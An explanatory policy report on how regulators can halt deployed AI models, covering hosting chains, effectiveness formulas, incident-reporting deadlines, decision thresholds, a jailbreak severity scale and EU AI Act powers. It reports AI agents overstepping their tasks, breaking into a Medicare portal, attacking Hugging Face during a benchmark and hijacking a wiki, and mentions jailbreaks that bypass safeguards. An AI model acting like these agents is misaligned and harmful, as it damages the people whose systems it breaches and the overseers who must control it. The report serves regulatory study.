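# How effective are regulatory emergency stops for deployed AI systems?

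## What it means to stop a deployed AI model, and how to measure success

A regulatory emergency stop is an official order that halts or restricts an AI model already in public use, before the issuing authority has reached a final decision on the merits. Governments have issued comparable orders against cars, aircraft and household products for decades. AI models are a newer and awkward target because a model can exist in many places at once. The core of a model is a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Most users never have the file and instead use an app or other software that sends requests over the internet to someone else's computer.

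An order therefore has to work through whoever controls those computers, and that may be several parties. In June 2026 a US government order led the American company Anthropic to disable its model Claude Fable 5 for every customer, three days after release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the model as available from the first day through Anthropic's own API (a connection that lets software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers), Amazon's cloud business AWS and Microsoft's Foundry platform.

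### How a model reaches its users, and who could switch it off

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, give nine examples of how a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) comes onto the market: a software library, an API, a download from a public hub, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own machines, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, and internal use that is essential to a service for others. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* states, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For someone trying to switch a model off, how it came onto the market matters less than who operates the running copy.

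The simplest case is stopping a model in the provider's own app and API. The provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) runs that copy and can turn it off without anyone else's help. According to 9to5Mac, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5, it told users that open sessions would end with an error, new sessions would start on their default model or on another Claude model, Opus 4.8, and API requests for Fable 5 would fail.

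On cloud platforms, it is harder to tell from outside who can shut a model down, because two services under the same brand can have different operators. On the service described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the models while AWS handles sign-in and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, which also sells Claude models to AWS customers, AWS runs everything and calls itself "the operating party". According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, model developers have no access to the accounts in which Bedrock deploys their models, so shutting a model down there is up to AWS. On Microsoft Foundry, customers can choose between Microsoft's machines and Anthropic's, and Anthropic operates the service on both, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Ownership of the machines therefore doesn't reliably show who can shut a model down.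 A cloud company that checks the credentials on each request could probably block a model it does not operate, but this is an inference from the design, and neither company documents it.

Resellers provide access to models that other companies run. OpenRouter, a large routing service, sends each request to one of the companies hosting the chosen model. If that host is down, OpenRouter by default tries the next host of the same model. It moves to a different model only if the customer has listed one in advance. OpenRouter could presumably drop a model from its catalogue. But if an order took only one of several hosts offline, OpenRouter would by default send the traffic to the others.

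Other companies also build the model into their products. GitHub, the code-hosting site, offered Fable 5 through Copilot, the programming assistant it sells, in ten places, including its website, phone apps and several code editors (GitHub, 2026). On June 12 it suspended the model in all of them and left the other Claude models running. GitHub also removes models for its own reasons. On July 31 it announced that it would remove six on September 1 and suggested a replacement for each (GitHub, 2026). Business customers have a switch as well, because Fable 5 stayed off in their accounts until an administrator enabled it.

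Once a model's weights have been downloaded, nobody can switch off every copy. Each holder controls the copies on its own machines, and the provider can at most take down the original download, which doesn't affect existing copies. A model with open weights, meaning weights published for anyone to download, may also have many commercial hosts. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a blog post by a company that sells access to coding models, names three outside hosts for MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model. The post is marketing, but it is correct that a customer who runs the weights on its own machines no longer needs anyone's API.

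### What an order can demand

Three of the usual terms describe what has to happen to the model. One is *restriction*, which narrows the model's use without ending it, for example by barring some users or countries, or by turning off one function. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to real AI incidents, uses the term more broadly and counts disabling a whole system as a restriction. Its example is much milder. OpenAI responded to criticism by changing how ChatGPT answers questions about personal difficulties and adding reminders to take breaks. An order could demand the same kind of change.

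A withdrawal ends further supply of a product, including stock already in shops, while a recall takes back, repairs or disables the units that users already have.

The AI Act has its own definitions of withdrawal and recall. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines withdrawal as "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system "made available to deployers" to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who chats with a model at home is not a deployer, so it is somewhat unclear how the definition of recall applies to a product with mostly private users.

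Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for an "AI system", which the Act distinguishes from a model. The model is the trained component, and the system is what someone builds around it, such as a chatbot. Yet under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request providers of general-purpose models to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 3 defines "making available on the market" for both systems and models, but readers have to apply the definitions of withdrawal and recall to models by analogy.

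When users can reach a model only through an API, withdrawal and recall amount to the same thing, because shutting the model off ends both new supply and existing use. Anthropic described what happened to Fable 5 as "recalling a commercial model" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), although no customer had a copy to return. The two differ for downloaded weights. Removing the download page is a withdrawal, but a recall would presumably require every holder to delete or disable their copy, and the Act does not spell out what that involves.

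Article 93 is also addressed to providers, who may not be able to shut the model off themselves. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a model remains its provider even if it uploads the model to a repository run by someone else. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would normally be the provider of a Claude model on Bedrock, even though AWS operates it. But if a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU and another company builds it into a system sold there anyway, that company counts as the provider.

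The remaining two terms describe the procedure for making an order, and either kind of order can impose a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall. An interim measure is a temporary order made during an investigation to prevent serious harm before the investigation ends. An emergency order takes effect before the authority has completed the usual steps, such as a hearing, because the danger seems too urgent to wait. It can be made with or without an investigation. *Emergency stop* covers all such orders against a deployed model.

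### Five measures of success

Stop orders are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of safety. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission faced the same problem with recalls, and its *Recall Effectiveness* judges them by results: whether the recall reduced the hazard, whether consumers heard of it, and whether it properly encouraged them to act. Stopping a hosted model depends less on users than recalling a faulty heater does, because the operator can cut off access whether or not users read the notice. The principle of judging by results still applies, and it leads to five measures.

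Three of them are delays. Time to notice runs from the start of the harm until an authority learns of it. Time to order runs from then until the authority issues the order, and includes gathering evidence, finding a legal power and deciding whether to act. Order-to-cutoff time runs from the order to the loss of access. Keeping them separate is useful because they have different causes and remedies. For example, a provider's ability to disable a model within an hour does not shorten the three months a regulator needs to decide.

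The fourth measure is coverage, the share of the model's harmful use that the order ends. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of an open model's harmful use goes through the provider's app and API, 25% through clouds and resellers, and 15% through downloaded copies. An order that completely shuts the first two routes has a coverage of 0.85, and enforcing it faster would not raise that figure. Coverage is hard to observe. Companies can count total traffic, but people who misuse a model have more reason than most users to look for a way around the block, so coverage of harmful use may well be lower than the traffic figures suggest.

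The fifth is how long the effect lasts. An order can lapse or be lifted, and its effect can also weaken while it is still in force. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is the best-studied example. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared daily Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, with an estimate of what both would have been without the ban. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose significantly. A later paper on the ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), describes circumvention as relatively easy, but it had no daily data on the use of VPNs, the most common such tool, so it could not quantify coverage.

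The losses a stop causes have to be weighed against all five. Italy is again the source of an estimate, though a shaky one. Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries, and found that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. But the 2024 paper found that output and quality at first rose among less experienced users, so a regulator that expected the first result would have overestimated the losses for some of the people affected. A stop also causes losses even if the suspected fault turns out not to be real, in which case it has no benefit.

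### A formula for the harm that remains

A small formula shows how delay and coverage combine. Let the model cause harm at a constant rate of r per day, and look at a period of H days from the start of the harm. Let T be the total delay, which is the sum of the three times above, and c the coverage. Until day T the harm runs at the full rate and comes to rT. For the remaining H − T days only the uncovered share goes on, which adds r(1 − c)(H − T). So:

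remaining harm = rT + r(1 − c)(H − T)

Without an order, the harm would be rH. Subtracting the harm with an order from this gives the harm averted, rc(H − T), which is a share c(1 − T/H) of rH.

The inputs below are invented. They set r = 1 and H = 180, so one unit is one day of unchecked harm. A delay of 11.2 days might consist of 7 days to notice, 4 days to issue the order and 0.2 days (just under five hours) to cut access. In the slow case, the decision takes 80 days longer.

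| Case | T (days) | c | Harm before cutoff | Harm after cutoff | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high coverage | 11.2 | 0.98 | 11.2 | 3.4 | about 92% |
| Fast, low coverage | 11.2 | 0.30 | 11.2 | 118.2 | about 28% |
| Slow, high coverage | 91.2 | 0.98 | 91.2 | 1.8 | about 48% |

Because the two factors multiply, a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. With a coverage of 0.30, even an order on the first day averts only 30%. The slow order averts much more than the fast one with low coverage. At a coverage of 0.98, an order could take effect as late as day 128 and still avert as much as the order with 0.30 coverage did from day 11. The time between order and cutoff hardly matters in these examples. If the provider had taken two days instead of five hours in the first case, the share averted would have dropped by about one percentage point.

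This model is deliberately crude. For example, it assumes that the stop holds until day H. If the order ends after 19 days, as the Fable 5 suspension did, and the AI system returns unchanged, the stop in the first case averts about 10% of the harm instead of 92%. If the provider fixes the fault before the order ends, the benefit continues afterward.

The formula's larger omission is substitution. It counts a blocked harmful use as averted, but the user may switch to another model, or another copy, that can do the same thing. If half the blocked users do so and cause as much harm as before, the effective coverage in the first case is 0.49, and the share of harm averted falls to about 46%.

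It is hard to say how often this happens. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the Fable 5 suspension as a natural experiment on users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Many of them switched to Opus 4.8, and the study found that they had not got more work done with the higher-scoring Fable 5. The evidence is limited because it includes only three days of Fable 5 use before the suspension, and it concerns programmers at work, not attackers. It suggests that a stop does little harm to ordinary users when a good replacement is available. But misuse may move to the replacement just as easily, unless the replacement is less capable of the harmful task or better guarded.

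Traffic data support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary on OpenRouter's figures, puts Anthropic's share of traffic at 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release and 17.6% in the last week of June, while the share of the Chinese GLM models rose from 0% to 6.7%. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before the release, so about half of its fall only reversed the release-week rise. A new GLM model also came out during the suspension, and some of the users who moved to GLM would probably have tried it anyway.

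The share of harm that an order averts also depends on when the harm occurs. If the harm doubles every 30 days, the slow order with high coverage averts about 87% of the 180-day total, compared with 48% when harm is constant, because most of the total falls in the last months. But the harm done before the cutoff equals 313 days of harm at the starting rate, compared with 91 when harm is constant. A regulator facing a growing harm should therefore look at the absolute figure, because the percentage averted can rise even as the damage gets worse. If a model's misuse instead does all its damage in the first ten days, say because attackers steal what they want and leave, an order that takes effect on day 11 averts nothing, whatever its coverage.

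## Noticing that a model is misbehaving and deciding whether to act

Regulators can stop a model only if they learn that something is wrong, and they usually depend on others to tell them. The provider is best placed to do this because it can search its records of what the model did. Laws in the EU and the United States therefore require providers to report certain incidents within a few days. In the best-documented case of 2026, though, much of the delay came before the provider had discovered the incident, when no such deadline would have begun to run.

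### Reporting deadlines in the EU, California and New York

Four texts set reporting deadlines. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps run critical infrastructure. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary code of practice, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets a separate timetable for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the reporting rules of the RAISE Act, which also covers developers of very large models.

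| Text | Deadline for the first report | The clock starts when | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | Formally yes, but its reach is unclear |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | the provider becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, for companies that signed |
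| SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | the developer discovers the incident | Yes |
| RAISE Act | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 72 hours | the developer discovers the risk (24 hours), or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred (72 hours) | No, from January 1, 2027 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the article's starting date. But the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little effect before then.

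The deadlines in Article 73 are maximums, and a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take "appropriate measures". None of the other three texts sets a deadline for the authority's response. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. A provider that wants to test a repair therefore has a reason to report early.

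If a provider does not answer a customer that has deployed its model within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the customer, according to Freshfields, a law firm that summarised the Commission's consultation on incident reporting. The code of practice asks signatories to look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers, and to tell users and other companies where they can report one. In the first report, the provider must state what it has done about the incident and what it recommends that the authorities do. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

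SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of the model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone would often fall outside all four categories.

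In July 2026, within a year of the passage of California's AI safety law, SB 53, OpenAI's agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and the law's author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The EU rules did better, though perhaps by luck. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

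### Ninety-two days from breach to prime minister

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages to reconstruct the clearest example of a slow report. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

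OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

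News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, at least 29 between its discovery and its email, and nine inside the government. If a rule like the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches had applied, and OpenAI became aware on August 12, the email would have been due on August 17, 24 days before it was sent. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due 26 days before it was sent. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time before OpenAI knew, because both deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident.

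An emergency stop for deployed models would not have applied to this agent, which OpenAI was running internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The case is still informative because OpenAI had the advantage of running the agent itself and holding the records when it searched for misbehaviour. A provider whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operates, would probably have fewer records to search.

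The Medicare breach was one of several incidents that came to light late. In September OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the last four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The total is a poor guide to how OpenAI compares with its rivals, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents, and one that publishes nothing will appear to have none. A regulator that used such counts to choose its targets would penalize companies for disclosing incidents.

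### Victims, journalists, competitors and testers

The victim of an AI model's misbehavior sometimes notices it before the developer does. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, the Hugging Face attack began when several models accessed Hugging Face during a benchmark OpenAI had given them to measure their maximum hacking ability. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. But a victim may see only an intrusion, without knowing that an AI model carried it out or which company's model it was. The victim is then likely to report it to the police, and an AI regulator may hear of it late or never.

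In another case, according to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. SB 53 protects employees who report a danger to the authorities only if the danger stems from a catastrophic risk or the employer has broken the law, so an employee worried about a hijacked wiki could not be confident of protection.

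California also takes reports from the public, through the same portal that developers use. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, describes the portal in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports but says only that it "may" review those from the public. New York's law makes the same distinction.

Competitors and business partners have the skill to find faults that ordinary users would miss. The US order against Claude Fable 5 came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, although Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding was serious. Amazon sells access to Claude and also develops models of its own, so it has commercial reasons both to keep quiet about a fault and to exaggerate one. These motives are a good reason to have someone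 else repeat the test, but not to ignore the report.

Independent testers have weaker commercial motives, but they depend on what the provider lets them see. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator that had read only the public version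 would have been too reassured.

A government can also test models itself. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company changed them and found both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Testers can find a weakness this way before anyone exploits it, but not learn what users do with the model afterward.

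Formal investigations tend to come later. California's attorney general opened one into OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and had served a subpoena by early October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Australian Signals Directorate had published its notice about the attack more than five weeks before the investigation opened. Such investigations are too slow for first noticing a fault, but they can compel a company to hand over evidence, which is useful for deciding whether to keep a stop in place.

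### When the evidence is strong enough

When a report arrives, the regulator usually doesn't know whether the fault is real, and waiting to find out has a price. A simple rule is to act when the probability that the fault is real, multiplied by the harm that a stop would avert, exceeds the cost of stopping. Let p be that probability, D the harm that a real fault does per week, a the share of that harm that a stop would avert, and C the weekly cost of the stop to legitimate users and the provider. The regulator should act if p × a × D > C, or equivalently:

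p > C / (a × D)

Here a is the effective coverage from the previous section, which already accounts for substitution. C is not multiplied by p because the stop costs the same either way.

As an invented example, suppose that stopping a model causes 5 units of harm a week and a real fault causes 100. If the stop averts 90% of the fault's harm, it is justified when the probability of a fault is above 5/90, or about 5.6%. If misusers can easily switch to another model and the stop averts only 20%, the threshold rises to 5/20, or 25%. A regulator who puts the probability at 10% should stop the model in the first case, where the stop averts 9 units of expected harm, and leave it running in the second, where it averts only 2. Two regulators who agree about the fault can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how easily misusers can switch to another model.

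The threshold is low in the first case, but a single report may still not reach it. Suppose that 2% of comparable models have a fault of the reported kind, and that a tester's method flags 80% of faulty models but also 10% of sound ones. After one positive result, the probability that the model is faulty is about 14%, because most flagged models are sound. That is enough to justify a stop that averts 90% of the harm, but not one that averts 20%. A second positive result from an independent test would raise the probability to about 57%, which is enough to justify either stop. Two testers who try the same prompts are not independent, so their agreement adds much less evidence.

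METR's doubts matter in the opposite case, when the provider looks for a fault and finds none. Suppose the regulator initially puts the probability of a fault at 10%, and the provider's monitoring never raises a false alarm. If the monitoring would catch 90% of real faults, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%, and the regulator can leave the model alone. If it would catch only 30%, the probability falls only to about 7%, which is still above the 5.6% threshold, so the regulator should act. The regulator therefore needs an estimate of how good the monitoring is before it can rely on a report that found no fault.

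An emergency stop is provisional, so the regulator doesn't have to decide whether to remove the model permanently. If a conclusive test takes a week, the regulator only has to compare a week with the model running and a week without it. The length of the stop cancels out of the formula if harm and cost both accrue steadily. In practice, some costs come at the start, such as when customers rebuild their software around another model. With a one-off cost of 20 units added to the example, a one-week stop that averts 90% of the harm is justified only if the fault is at least about 28% likely to be real, compared with about 11% for a four-week stop. A short stop can therefore be harder to justify than its weekly cost suggests. A regulator that learns after a week that the fault is not real should still lift the order, so the lower threshold is not a reason to prolong a stop.

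The rule works worst for very large harms. If a real fault would do 10,000 units of harm a week, the threshold drops to about one in 1,800, and nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably. One response is precaution, and the signatories of the EU code recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle" for systemic risks that the available science cannot yet fully assess. But someone could claim a one-in-1,800 chance of disaster for almost any advanced model, and a regulator that acted on every such claim would have to stop them all. A sensible minimum is for the regulator to ask for evidence about the particular model, such as a test that someone else can repeat, before it includes very large harms in the calculation.

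### Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks

*Redeploying Fable 5*, published by Anthropic on June 30, 2026, proposed a common four-criterion scale for one kind of evidence, jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The jailbreak unlocks abilities that significantly speed up even experts |
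| Breadth | The technique works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | One prompt, or a second try, is enough |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already widely known and available online |

The criteria fit the decision rule fairly well. Capability gain largely measures substitution, because stopping a model averts little harm if a weaker one can do the same thing. Breadth affects how much harm a real fault can do, and the last two criteria affect how soon that harm arrives. But the scale leaves out the probability that the finding is real and the losses a stop would cause, so a regulator cannot decide whether to act from a score alone. It also covers only people who misuse a model, which leaves out cases like the Medicare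 agent, which had been asked to research medical spending and misbehaved without a jailbreak.

Anthropic published the scale as a draft, which it was still developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It had not said which total scores should lead to which responses, except that it would begin deploying mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. That commitment covered Anthropic's own conduct and did not address what a government should do with the same score.

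One objection is that a provider should not set the test for its own recall. The measured capability gain depends on which other models the tester compares and how hard the tester tries to get the same result from them. A provider whose product is at stake has an incentive to try hard. The partners do not remove this problem, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to Claude.

Even honest scores can mislead a regulator that considers models one at a time. If five similar models share a fault, each scores low on capability gain because the other four can do the same thing, so the regulator will never act. In the invented example, each model alone has a threshold of 25%. Suppose that each does 100 units of harm a week, and that stopping all five together costs 25 units and averts 90% of the total harm. The threshold for a joint stop falls back to 5.6%. The real cost would be higher,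 since legitimate users would have no close substitute either. Even so, a low score for one model can mean that the regulator should assess several together, and companies that score only their own products will not see this.

There is still a reasonable case for involving providers. They hold the usage records, know how their safeguards work, and can often score a finding within hours, while a regulator without its own testers might need weeks. Anthropic, one such provider, wants regulation that applies equally to all developers of advanced models. In a workable division of labor, the provider would supply a first score with its evidence, an independent tester would choose the comparison models and repeat the test, and the regulator would set the threshold. If a stop has to take effect within days, the regulator would need the tester under contract, with access to the model, before the first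 report arrives.

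## Which laws let a regulator stop a model

EU law includes a power to act against general-purpose models specifically. The United States has no federal statute that lets an agency recall an AI model, so American authorities depend on consumer protection law and the courts. In Britain and China, the most useful powers apply to online services or personal data and affect models only indirectly.

### The EU's route from alert to recall

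Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 88, the Commission must give this work to its AI Office, and national authorities can ask the Commission to step in. The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, providers of models that came onto the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

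The process can begin with an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, which covers the most capable ones. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of members must agree, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then investigate after informing a board of member states' representatives, but it has no duty to act and no deadline for responding.

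The Commission can also start without an alert. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model. But the EU has had trouble hearing about incidents in time. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

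The Commission's next tool is an information request. *Article 91* lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance, by a deadline set in each request. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without having to request information first.

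The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), set out the power to evaluate in much more detail. The Commission can ask for the model weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a call for applications. Before August the Commission had to rely on providers' goodwill. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's model Mythos for months before the company agreed in June.

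After gathering evidence, the Commission may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's text of Article 93, the measure need only be "necessary and appropriate". Asking for risk mitigation is a milder step but has a stricter condition, because an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Read literally, the article would therefore let the Commission request a recall without having evaluated the model. A court would probably still expect solid evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

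At each of these stages, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the dialogue precedes a recall request, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can offer remedies to end an investigation. This process could quickly secure a narrow restriction, but it also gives a provider a reason to prolong the dialogue while the model stays online.

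The provider also has a right to be heard before an authority imposes a measure. Article 94 of the Act applies Article 18 of the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which gives companies at least ten working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

| Step | Needed before a recall request? | Time limit |
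|---|---|---|
| Panel alert (Article 90) | No | None for the Commission's response |
| Information request (Article 91) | No, but needed before an evaluation of compliance | The Commission sets one in each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Not expressly | The Commission sets one for giving access; none for finishing |
| Structured dialogue | No | None |
| Hearing (Article 94) | Yes, unless the matter is urgent | At least 10 working days |
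| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Not applicable | None in the article |
| Fine (Article 101) | No, it comes afterward | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

Most of the limits protect the provider or speed up its answers, and none sets a deadline for the Commission's decision. As an invented example, suppose that the Commission allows 14 days for an information request, takes 30 days for an evaluation and holds a hearing of ten working days (14 calendar days). Those steps add 58 days. If the fault took a week to notice, a request made after those steps and obeyed within five hours would avert about 63% of the harm over 180 days, by the formula in the first section with a coverage of 0.98. An order made four days after the fault was noticed would avert about 92%.

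### What happens if the provider refuses

A provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% maximum therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% for ignoring information requests, but the current Article 101 has a single maximum for all violations.

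The Commission cannot impose the fine quickly. It first has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. A draft of the procedural rules set the minimum at 14 days, according to the law firm CMS. The provider's lawyers can also inspect the Commission's file, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Even the maximum fine may not be enough to make a provider comply with a long stop. Suppose a provider has an annual turnover of €20 billion, €8 billion of which comes from the model. A stop would cost it about €154 million in revenue a week, and the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the provider considered only these two amounts, it would be better off refusing any stop it expected to last more than about four weeks. The comparison is rough, because the provider would save some computing costs during a stop,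 and a refusal would alarm its customers and invite further action.

A daily penalty would close this gap because it would grow until the provider complied. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in a sentence about how to set the amount, but it does not expressly authorise the Commission to impose them. Article 93 also gives the Commission no express power to cut access itself, or to order a cloud company that is not the provider to do so.

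### The urgent procedure

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. The Commission added them in Article 5(3) of its procedural rules, which entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

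The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. It does not have to evaluate the model, and it issues a binding decision, not a request. In principle, it could therefore act within days of a credible report.

The Commission must find an infringement before it can act, even when a model is dangerous. A provider that had followed every rule and still released a model with an unforeseen fault could argue that the Commission had no grounds to act. This argument may seldom protect providers of the most capable models, because the Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a serious fault is a sign that they did this badly. Providers of older models have a better defence until their grace period ends in August 2027.

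A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to make the order. The Commission adopted the procedural rules under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither expressly lets it create a new kind of order. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers withdrawal and that the rules only settle how to use that power quickly. This seems a fair answer for an order that keeps a model off the market, but a weaker one for any measure Article 93 does not mention. A provider that wanted to delay an order would have good reason to raise the point in court.

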